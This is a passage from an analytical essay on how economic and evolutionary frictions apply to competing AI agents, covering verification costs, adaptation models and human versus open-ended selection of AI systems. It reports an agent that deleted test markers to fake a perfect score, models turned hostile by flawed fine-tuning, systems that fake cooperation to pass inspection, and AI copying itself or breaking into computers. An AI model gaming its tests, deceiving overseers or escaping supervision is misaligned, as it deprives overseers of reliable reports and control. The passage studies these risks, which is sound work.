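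Gibbons and Henderson sort the explanations into four kinds of problem. Managers with a problem of perception do not know that they are behind. Those with a problem of inspiration know that they are behind, but not what to do about it. Those with a problem of motivation know what to do but lack a reason to do it, and those with a problem of implementation try hard but cannot get the organisation to change. The Indian managers seem to have had problems of perception and inspiration, and perhaps of implementation too. In Sialkot, the cutters' lack of motivation left some owners with a problem of perception.

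Verification costs bear on all four, but Gibbons and Henderson are most interested in implementation. Many valuable practices depend on instructions that nobody can turn into exact rules. The retailer Nordstrom told its sales staff to "use their good judgment in all situations", and Toyota asked production workers to keep improving how they worked. A court could not decide whether an employee had shown good judgment or whether the employer had rewarded it fairly. These practices therefore rest on relational contracts, shared understandings that hold only because both sides want the relationship to continue.

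Suppose an owner promises staff a bonus of 10 for using good judgement this year. Breaking the promise would save 10, but the staff would then do the minimum, which would cost the owner 2 a year from next year on. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 2/0.1 = 20 today, so the owner will pay the bonus. If the business might soon close and the owner discounts the future at 25% as a result, the loss is worth only 2/0.25 = 8, so the owner will break the promise. The staff can predict this, so they have no reason to make the effort. A rival could therefore know everything about Nordstrom's instruction to use good judgement, copy the words, and still not get the behaviour, because its staff may not expect it to keep its promises.

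The example concerns credibility, or whether to believe a promise. Gibbons and Henderson add a problem of clarity, or whether the other person understands what the promise means. An employee may sincerely use their best judgement and still do something the owner did not want, and the owner may mistake the misunderstanding for cheating. Gibbons and Henderson describe their ideas about clarity as speculative and know of no formal model of it. If they are right, some practices would spread slowly even among people who trusted one another completely.

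### Cheap production and expensive checking

In the Indian and Pakistani factories, the cost of finding out whether a change was an improvement was one of several obstacles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats this cost as the main limit on what advanced AI can add to an economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, machines keep getting cheaper, while people check the machines' work about as slowly as they do now.

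The model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. With i for a task's position and K for the available computing power and knowledge,

cost to automate = i/K

A firm automates a task when this cost is below w, the wage it would have to pay a person. As K grows, the cost of every task falls towards zero. The cost of checking a task is different:

cost to verify = w × t/S

Here t is the time before anyone can tell how well the work turned out, and S is the amount of human experience available. A programming error may show up within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. A long wait is expensive even if nobody does much during it, because whoever approved the work remains responsible for the outcome. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often tell early how something will end. Firms check a task only if the cost is below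 some budget B, which limits them to tasks with t less than BS/w, and more computing power does not raise this limit.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the time tasks take to show results is spread evenly between zero and ten years and is unrelated to how hard they are to automate. At first, machines are cheaper than people for half of all tasks, and firms can afford to check tasks that show results within four years. The table shows what happens when computing power doubles and human experience then falls by a quarter.

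| | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Both | Cheap to automate but too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| After computing power doubles | 100% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| After experience also falls | 100% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the first column minus the second. It grows from 10 to 60 and then 70 percentage points. The last column measures the danger more directly, because it counts the work that firms could hand to machines but could not afford to check.

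Experience falls in the model because people gain it by doing the work that machines take over. If people spend a share T of their time on hands-on work or realistic practice, and lose a fraction d of their experience each year, experience settles at T/d. With d at 0.1, cutting T from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers experience from 4 to 3, as in the table. Junior staff lose the routine jobs where they would have learned to spot mistakes, and the experts who correct the machines' work produce the data that developers use to automate more of the work.

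In this model, firms may adopt a change without testing it when part of the possible loss falls on other people. The change in the earlier example gains 5 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise loses 3. If other people bear 2 of that 3, the company expects 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 from adopting the change untested, although the average effect on everyone together is still −0.6. Testing first would bring the company 1.5 minus the cost of the test, so it would pay at most 0.7 for one. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unchecked AI systems for this reason, and they recommend stricter liability, which would make the company bear the whole loss.

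So the difficulty of verifying improvements, which keeps a careful company from changing, can also lead a less accountable one to change for the worse. In the second case, competition favours whatever looks good before the results arrive and does not bring the population closer to the best available practice.

### Proofs, tests and matters of judgement

Catalini and colleagues treat wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they do not fit the model to data. Their most important assumption is that machines cannot safely take over most of the checking. If they could, the cost of verification would fall with K just as the cost of automation does, and the gap might never open.

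The model allows AI to check AI at a cost that falls towards zero, but it multiplies the rate at which systems drift from what people want by a "correlation penalty", assumed to be much larger than one. The penalty is included because a checker trained like the system it checks may make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of the errors, regardless of their cause, leaves 1% of answers wrong and unnoticed. Now suppose four-fifths of the errors come from blind spots the checker shares, and it misses a tenth of the rest. It then misses 82% of the errors, leaving 8.2% of answers wrong and unnoticed. A second checker with the same blind spots would hardly reduce that figure.

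The size of the penalty therefore depends on how similar the mistakes are. Researchers can measure this similarity, and developers can influence it by using a checker with different training or one that does not learn from data at all. The paper does not estimate the size of the penalty.

Formal proof checking is an extreme example of this. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The part that does the checking can be short enough for experts to read in full, and its result doesn't depend on what the proof's writer believes. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could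 not check all of the computer calculations. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof for proof assistants, which had checked all of it by 2014.

Most of that project's expense was the human labour of writing the formal proof. AI systems can now write such proofs too, so both writing and checking them become cheaper as computing does. People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant, but a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. The assumption that human time limits verification is therefore mostly false for this kind of work.

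Catalini and colleagues would not regard this as a counterexample. They list mathematical proofs among the cases of "easy verification", and they count any check that machines can measure, such as an automatic software test, as part of production. They therefore define human verification as whatever machines cannot yet check, so it is true by definition that machines don't do it. The substantial question is how much work will remain in that category.

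Some work outside mathematics can also be made checkable by machine. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The program had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, though AI could greatly reduce that effort. But the proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover leaks of secrets through the timing of operations. Machine-checking that a program meets its specification doesn't show whether the specification left out something important.

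Ordinary tests leave out much of what the customer wants. Catalini and colleagues describe software that passes every test but contains a hidden security weakness, and a teaching program that keeps students satisfied by giving them the answers. Fast agents that choose changes by their test scores will find more real improvements, but also more ways to score well without improving anything. Whether faster testing helps depends on how closely the score follows what the customer wants.

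Some work has no agreed test. A company that adopts a new long-term strategy may need ten years to see how it turns out, and more computing power will not produce that result sooner. Developers can shorten the wait somewhat by testing an AI system on old decisions with known results. For example, a lender can check whether a system would have predicted which borrowers from ten years ago defaulted. This works less well for unusual decisions or when conditions have changed, and AI systems remain less reliable than human experts at judging research proposals. The assumption behind the model looks much stronger here, but it depends on the wait for results, which human checkers also face.

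People may also disagree about what would count as success. If half the partners in a firm want it to grow and the other half want it to stay small and friendly, no test can show that a merger was an improvement. Even if a machine correctly forecast all of the merger's effects, that would not settle the disagreement, because it is about values.

Competition among AI agents should therefore bring fast, reliable improvement in work such as proofs and well-specified code, and slower or more careless change where good tests are missing. The bookkeeping company, for example, can calculate exactly what it would save by closing its sound archive, but it might need years to learn whether customers or staff had stayed because of it. The company will probably keep the archive open if it insists on evidence before making a change. But if it counts only the effects it can measure easily, it will close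 the archive and may never find out whether that was a mistake.

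## Which frictions AI agents would escape and which they would keep

Several of the frictions described so far come from features of bodies, brains and offices that software lacks. Anyone who has a program's file can copy the program, including whatever it has learned, and designers can change it deliberately. But AI agents would still sell to customers whose tastes may change, rely on technical standards they cannot change alone, and often have no easy way to tell whether a new method is better. The table shows what would probably happen to each friction if agents broadly like today's did most of the competing.

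| Friction | What happens to it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying time | Mostly lost, although each copy needs hardware | Ordinary practice with software |
| Loss of learned traits between generations | Lost | Ordinary practice with software |
| Waiting for useful variants to arise by chance | Mostly lost where good tests exist | Mathematical models and AI systems that redesign themselves |
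| Entangled traits | New form, easier to undo | Experiments on retraining models |
| Structural inertia | Weaker inside agents, kept by the firms around them | Adoption surveys, but no study of firms made up only of agents |
| Uncertainty | Kept, and possibly greater | Theory |
| Lock-in | Weaker between an agent's own parts, kept between users | Theory and firms' reliance on particular models |
| Verification cost | Lost where machines can check results, kept elsewhere | Tests of how well models choose experiments and judge proposals |

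### Copying and inheritance

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Copying the file takes minutes or hours, whereas a company must find, hire and train people to double its staff. Every running copy needs chips and electricity, so the total number of agents can grow only as fast as the hardware and the efficiency of the software allow. This limit does little to slow selection, because one type of agent can replace another on the same chips overnight. The pace of selection then depends on how often the people or programs choosing between agents review their choice.

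Copying also solves the problem of inheritance that Winter raised about firms. A factory's productivity lead soon fades, and an animal's young do not inherit what it learned, but a copied model keeps everything the original learned. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that traits can also pass between unrelated models. They expect developers to share improvements so widely that the family tree of AI systems becomes tangled, and they expect new systems to differ from old ones in large jumps instead of small steps. A good idea could then spread through an industry without its inventor gaining any market share.

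However, exact copying can slow adaptation. If a thousand bookkeeping companies all run the same model, selection has little to act on until somebody introduces a different one.

### How much time learning and design could save

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much faster a population adapts when its members can pass on what they learn, and how much faster still when they can search for improvements. In their model, all members of a generation meet the same one of two conditions. Only members that chose action A leave offspring under the first condition, and only those that chose action B do under the second. A lineage whose members all choose A therefore dies out the first time the second condition occurs. If the first condition has probability p, a lineage grows fastest over the long run when a fraction p of its members choose A.

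A lineage in which a different fraction f chooses A grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the shortfall growth regret:

growth regret = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the relative entropy that also gives the cost of mistaken beliefs in betting markets. If the best fraction is 0.7 and the lineage's fraction is 0.5, the regret is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.082 per generation. If this lineage and one with the best fraction started at the same size, the one with the best fraction would typically be 2.3 times as large after ten generations.

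The model then changes the environment once, so that most of the population is badly adapted while a small minority already behaves in the best way. Lo and Zhao compare three processes:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the minority outgrows the majority.
- In Lamarckian evolution, named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the majority also learns. It closes a fixed fraction of its remaining gap each generation and passes the improvement on.
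- In agent-directed evolution, the majority first produces several variants of its behaviour, keeps the best one, and then learns from there.

In their main example, the best fraction moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and one member in 10,000 already has the new behaviour. Learning closes 10% of the gap in each generation, and a single variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. Darwinian evolution takes about 145 generations to reduce growth regret to 1% of its initial level, Lamarckian evolution takes 22, and agent-directed evolution with one variant per generation takes 6.2.

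Much of the Darwinian delay occurs because few have the new behaviour at first. Making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, and if nobody has it, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. Learning removes this dependence, so an industry of agents that can learn would not have to wait for the descendants of one unusual agent to take over.

The ranking holds in the long run only if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap each generation, where Δ is the minority's initial growth advantage. In the example Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%. If learning closes only 1% of the gap each generation, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than the population that cannot learn at all. This is because slow learning improves the majority enough to weaken selection against it, and the minority typically loses its advantage before the minority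 reaches 1% of the population.

Trying more variants per generation helps less and less. The example takes 4.9 generations with two variants, 4.1 with five, and 3.7 with twenty. It could not take fewer than three with any number of variants, because even the best variant closes only half the gap. If one variant could close the whole gap, the benefit of more variants would have no upper limit, but it would grow only with the logarithm of their number.

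When variants cost money, there is a best number to produce. In the example, if each variant costs 5% as much as a generation's learning, the best number is five, or three if no variant can close more than a fifth of the gap. An agent that takes cost into account therefore tries fewer variants on harder problems, while one that optimizes only for speed tries as many as it can run at once. Lo and Zhao illustrate this with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in which about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found a solution in 88 hours.

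These figures show what AI agents could gain if verification took no effort. In the model, every attempt moves in the right direction, an evaluator always identifies the best variant, and the environment changes only once. If the best behaviour changed again every ten generations, the Darwinian population would hardly have begun to respond, while the agent-directed one would keep up. But if faster agents also made conditions change faster, part of that gain would disappear.

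### When redesign makes agents worse

In Harris's model, each AI system designs its successors, and a system's fitness is the amount of computing power people give it. Harris does not assume that new designs are improvements. No design ever appears twice, so the possible histories form an endlessly branching tree.

Fitness does not have to rise in the model. If each system designs a single successor and every successor is slightly worse, average fitness can fall to zero, because people have no better system to choose. This could not happen under Fisher's theorem, which assumes that offspring are exactly like their parents.

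Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the tree can reach if that level is finite and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy is an exact copy that only ever produces more exact copies. Suppose the best design doubles its numbers each generation, but nine-tenths of its successors are failed redesigns. If the remaining tenth are exact copies that redesign themselves in the same way, their line shrinks to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of its size each generation. If they are locked, their line doubles each generation and outgrows everything that multiplies more slowly.

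A weaker condition is that every system has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a minimum for the population's long-run growth, but average fitness may keep rising and falling forever. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of failures can keep reappearing even when systems make locked copies.

Developers can meet the stronger condition fairly easily, because they can store a model's file and return to it if its successor performs worse. Organisms have no equally reliable backup, although Lenski's frozen bacteria come close. But a stored version preserves fitness only if somebody keeps running it and can tell that it is better than the new one. Harris also leaves out several things real developers do, such as merging two systems or changing their designs in response to a rival.

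### Entangled traits

In Lo and Zhao's model, behaviour is a single number, so improving it cannot damage anything else. Real AI models use the same weights for many purposes, so changing one trait can change others, much as selection on one trait can change others that share its genes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code.

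The entanglement was much easier to undo than a genetic correlation. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour. A breeder may need dozens of generations to separate two correlated traits, while a developer can do it in an afternoon if they notice the problem.

So tying a valued practice to a profitable one would protect it less. For example, an agent could probably learn to take care with invoices but not with old recordings.

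### What remains of inertia

Much of the resistance in Hannan and Freeman's theory comes from people who have to learn new roles or who stand to lose their position. An agent doesn't need months to get used to new instructions. In the later theory's terms, a company run by agents may be just as intricate as one run by people but much less viscous, meaning that its units adjust faster. If each unit adjusted in a day instead of three months, the ten-unit reorganisation described earlier would take ten unit-days instead of thirty unit-months. The company can also try the new arrangement on a copy of itself first. This should improve its foresight, and rigidity was an advantage because foresight was poor.

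Customers would still want reliability and accountability. A hospital could replace its scheduling agent in an hour, but might need a year to show a regulator that the new one was safe.

Nobody has followed a population of firms made up only of agents, so the best evidence comes from ordinary firms that adopt AI. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. These numbers fit the idea that organisations change more slowly than the technology they buy. They don't prove it, because a small restaurant that doesn't use AI may be right that it has little need for it.

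*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents. The extended equation has separate terms for selection between firms, among the people in a firm and among its agents, and for how each group's performance affects the other's success. The theory has no empirical estimates yet, but it shows that agents can improve quickly while the firm hardly changes. New companies could avoid this problem by starting with agents, just as new airlines avoided the old airlines' habits after 1978.

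### Uncertainty and lock-in

A faster agent would still not know next year's prices. If agents make markets more volatile by inventing and copying more quickly, they make waiting more valuable.

But waiting is worthwhile only when a change is hard to undo, and many changes to software are easy to reverse. An agent that keeps the old version can adopt a new one at once and go back if the new one works worse. Agents should therefore be quick to change their own methods but still hesitate over chips, buildings and long contracts. Closing an archive of sound recordings is hard to reverse if the recordings are physical and the company would have to sell or destroy them, but easy to reverse if they are digital files that the company can store for almost nothing.

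Lock-in between an agent's own parts should weaken for a similar reason. The company that had to change its records, staff and prices together could create copies of itself with all eight combinations of old and new, and compare them in a week. With many more parts, it would have too many combinations to try and would miss some better designs.

Lock-in between users depends on other people's choices, which fast copying does not change. Some American companies may now be creating it. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warned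 that removing the models later would take years.

The chairs regard the models as a security risk and want to keep them out of federal work, so they have a reason to stress how hard removal would be. The speed of adoption suggests switching was easy at first. Switching may become harder as firms customise a model and build other software around it, but this is still a forecast.

Agents might agree on a coordinated switch more easily than people, because they could show one another the code that determines what they will do. To trust each other's promises, they would still need to verify that each was running the code it had shown.

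### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Two tests of AI models from 2026 suggest that this last friction will weaken unevenly. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model or the expert chose the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power to match the best human attempt on each task. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the computing power needed to test ideas falls this quickly, many ideas that were not worth testing last year will be worth testing next year.

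*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research without running any experiments. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human judge. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. The experts' verdicts are also opinions about the proposals rather than records of how the research turned out, so a model that disagreed may sometimes have been right.

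The difference between 60% and 77% accuracy can matter a lot. In the earlier example, a new way to match payments to invoices had a 30% chance of working. If a judge were right 77% of the time, acting on its advice would bring in about 0.67 on average. If the judge were right only 60% of the time, that would fall to 0.06, so almost any fee for the advice would be too high.

Fast search can also do harm when the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. Lo and Zhao extend their model to this case. Suppose the best fraction is 0.7 and an agent starts at 0.5, but the evaluator rewards agents for getting close to 0.3. The agent's score improves in every generation while its true growth regret rises from 0.082 to 0.339, and producing more variants makes it reach 0.3 sooner.

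Competition can eventually correct the error if some other lineage has the right behaviour and success depends on actual results. But it corrects large errors much faster than small ones, as it does with mistaken investors. Against agents that have settled at 0.3, the better lineage needs about 27 generations to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. If the evaluator had rewarded 0.6 instead, the regret would be only 0.022 and the same change would take about 425 generations.

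This has already happened on a small scale. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI coding agents rewrite their own code and keep versions that score well. Lo and Zhao recount that one of these agents was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. It got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

Harris reaches a related result about human judges. Suppose an AI system gets computing power partly for being useful and partly for making people think it is useful, and the two contributions add up. If the two traits evolve independently and the conditions for rising fitness hold, the population ends up with as much of each as the tree allows. Automatic tests would remove the reward for deceiving people, although systems could still exploit the tests. The result depends on the traits being independent, and they might not be, because a system that put effort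 into deception might have less left for being useful.

### How AI agents trade

If AI agents lost most of these frictions, they might trade as economics textbooks describe. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues, tested this with large language models. The models traded an asset whose true value they could work out, in a kind of experiment where people usually push the price far above that value before it crashes. The models mostly kept the price near the true value, and their strategies varied less than people's do.

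Prices near the textbook level are weak evidence that traders are clever. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed this in 1993 with programs that made random offers and followed only one rule, never to trade at a loss. In a standard auction market, these programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, mostly because of the market's rules.

In other settings, AI agents do not reach the competitive outcome. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing sellers. Prices rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high they went. Agents that avoid price wars earn more than they need to survive, and their owners could spend the difference on a sound archive.

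In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which some AI agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Sellers in such a market would adapt by replying faster, and product quality could fall. Buying agents that run on newer models may compare offers more carefully.

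All these experiments concern equilibrium in the economist's sense. None of them let successful agents multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear over many rounds, so they cannot show whether a population of agents would reach a state that no variant could invade. However, because the models' strategies are similar, selection would have little variation to act on.

### Who does the selecting

Removing frictions makes agents adapt faster to whatever determines which of them survive. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether people will continue to decide which agents survive. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that selection will therefore produce selfish systems that seek power.

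Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. People have bred many dogs to be obedient and gentle, and have killed or refused to breed the ones that bit. Domestication depends on who controls reproduction, so AI is domesticated as long as people decide which systems developers copy, change or discard. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army might breed AI systems for killing just as some people breed dogs for fighting. Systems that copied themselves without supervision would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave threat.

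The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. In Tierra, a simple example of the second kind, programs competed for computer memory and parasites evolved that nobody had designed.

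They find breeding less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them harder to fence in, but AI breeders select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive them or escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistance.

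In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also domesticated, since people chose the coding tests that decide which of its agents reproduce. Boudry published a shorter version of the argument in PNAS in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, published next to it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) objected that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the risk but notes that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

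The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to act against its owner's wishes. But more intelligent agents need not be more disobedient if developers also select against disobedience, as OpenAI has done at least once. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

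This is breeder selection of the kind Boudry describes, and OpenAI gave up a product launch in a very competitive market because of it. It also gives some support to Müller and colleagues, because the unwanted traits appeared even though the company was trying to avoid them. The tests caught one bad model, but outsiders can't tell from this how many they would miss.

A second disagreement concerns models with downloadable weights, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think that so many users choosing for so many purposes looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry calls it breeding by many breeders and observes that medieval crops arose the same way. Breeders who want different things may also produce variety, as dog breeders did.

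This choice of label matters less than it seems for the claim that competition removes what people value. Companies may each choose a model carefully without anyone choosing the overall result, which is how Assadi's evolutionary futures come about. The American companies that adopted Chinese models chose them for price, flexibility and quality. If the House chairs are right about the security risk, the whole country shares it, and a single company had little reason to take it into account.

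It is unclear how close an ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to copy themselves. They accept that this is not yet evolution, which would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways and compete over many generations. Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable limits.

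The two kinds of selection also leave agents with different frictions. A breeder has to judge which system is better, so verification slows the process, and mistaken tests can lead the breeder to choose worse systems. In an ecosystem, the systems that copy themselves most successfully become more common whether or not anyone has tested them. An ecosystem would therefore escape the need for verification, one of the frictions most likely to survive among AI agents, but it would select for success at copying instead of anything a person had chosen.

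## Would slower adaptation protect what people value?

Even if enough of these frictions persist among AI agents to keep adaptation slow, the traits people value could disappear, because friction also slows the changes that would protect them. The inertia that stops a bookkeeping company from closing its sound archive can also stop it from replacing a faulty program, and a regulator may need years to ban a practice that companies adopted in months.

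The formula for adaptation lag, v/r, implies that friction protects customers only if it slows the companies that mislead them more than it slows regulators. Suppose companies invent ten new ways to mislead customers each year, and regulators eliminate a fifth of those in use each year. The number in use settles at 10/0.2 = 50. If friction halves only the rate of invention, the number falls to 25. If it halves only the regulators' rate, the number rises to 100. If it halves both, the number stays at 50.

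### Lessons that are hard to undo

The same symmetry appears inside a single agent. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an AI agent that learns from experience whether to finish a task or obey a rule that forbids it. People reward the agent for obeying the rule. An automatic test, which checks only whether the agent finished the task, rewards it for breaking the rule. After h lessons from people and n from the test,

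chance of breaking the rule = (1 + n)/(2 + h + n)

After 100 lessons from people, the agent has about a 1% chance of breaking the rule, and it takes another 100 lessons from the test to raise that chance to one half. But deep training slows correction just as much as corruption. An agent that has had 100 lessons from the test needs 100 from people before it follows the rule half the time.

The first violation comes much sooner than the full reversal. If an inspector checks one decision at each lesson from the test, an agent that began with 100 lessons from people will probably break the rule within 12 of the test's lessons. An agent that began with 1,000 will probably break it within 37, so ten times the training delays the first violation only about three times as long. If a hundred copies of the second agent run at once and the inspector checks them all, the first violation will probably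 come within four lessons.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on simulated rewards. Some networks kept rehearsing everything they had experienced, while others learned only from the latest example. The networks first trained for a long time on rewards that stood for human judgement, and then on the test. After 21 lessons per situation from the test, a network that rehearsed broke the rules 12% of the time. Networks that did not rehearse broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four. But when the test came first, the rehearsing network still broke the rules about a tenth of the time after about 139 lessons per situation from people, whereas the network that did not rehearse improved almost immediately. These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Brennan and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on one.

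### A slow decline that looks like safety

Delay can also hide a loss until it is hard to reverse. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can either spend part of their resources on helping people or put everything into copying themselves. Helping reduces a system's growth by a fraction c. Selection can still favour it, because systems that share the same software may all fail at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them. If such a failure has probability p in each AI generation, selection favours systems that help in a share p/c of their actions. With a 5% chance of failure and a 10% reduction in growth, that share is one half.

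This result assumes that people always recognise the helpful systems and that no system can restore itself. The share falls, possibly to zero, if people make mistakes or if systems become more independent. If people help all systems equally and helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per generation, the ratio of systems that always help to systems that never help falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations.

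In other cases the decline is slow. Lo and Zhao simulated what would happen after people stopped controlling which systems could copy themselves. In three cases, systems still helped in at least 87% of their actions, on average, after one human generation. But selection was pushing that share towards 48%, 38% and 20%, and it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. In this model, the human population eventually dies out if AI becomes very abundant and helps in less than a third of its actions. In the third case, people in the first generation would have seen a small change and might well have concluded that the systems were safe.

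People would also find it harder to act later. If they start to reward helpful systems only after control has ended, those systems have to grow back from whatever share they have left. Slow selection, which at first protected these systems, then delays their recovery.

### When buyers cannot see quality

Verification costs are a friction that can speed up the erosion of what people value. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof considered used cars, which sellers know more about than buyers do. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth to them, so owners of good cars keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

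The same can happen to bookkeepers. Suppose careful work costs a bookkeeping company 8 per client and is worth 12 to the client, while careless work costs 5 and is worth 6. Checking the work is too expensive for clients, so they pay the average value. If half the companies are careful, clients pay 9, so a careful company earns 1 per client and a careless one earns 4, which lets the careless company grow faster. If clients could see the difference, the careful company could earn up to 4 and the careless one at most 1, so the careful company could grow faster instead.

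When a share q of companies is careful, clients pay 6 + 6q, which covers the cost of careful work only if q is at least one third. Suppose the extra profit gives careless companies an advantage of 0.1 a year. The careful ones then fall from half the market to a third in about seven years (ln 2/0.1). After that, they lose money on every client and have to close or become careless. Without this threshold, selection at the same pace would take 46 years to reduce them from half the market to 1%.

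Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can prevent such a collapse. AI agents might also help by checking quality for buyers. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should train agents to detect bad behaviour and explain to other agents what is wrong with it. One agent's check could then inform many buyers, so each would spend less on checking.

Penalising selfish systems can backfire when inspection is only fairly reliable. In another part of their model, Lo and Zhao suppose that people allow fewer copies of systems they judge to be selfish, and that their judgement is wrong one time in ten. Honest cooperation reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it by 15%, and escaping supervision by 20%. Honest systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Selfish systems grow fastest if the penalty is weaker,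 and fakers do if it is stronger, because in this model fakers always pass inspection while honest systems sometimes fail it by mistake.

### Training language models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when they learn to compete. They told two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who compared two messages at a time, explained what they thought of them and chose one.

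El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and trained the model to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought. Each model made one pass through about a thousand products, candidates or stories.

With text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of sales contests, 54.9% of election contests and 52.4% of social media contests. For Qwen, the figures were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. El and Zou then used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content.

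| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
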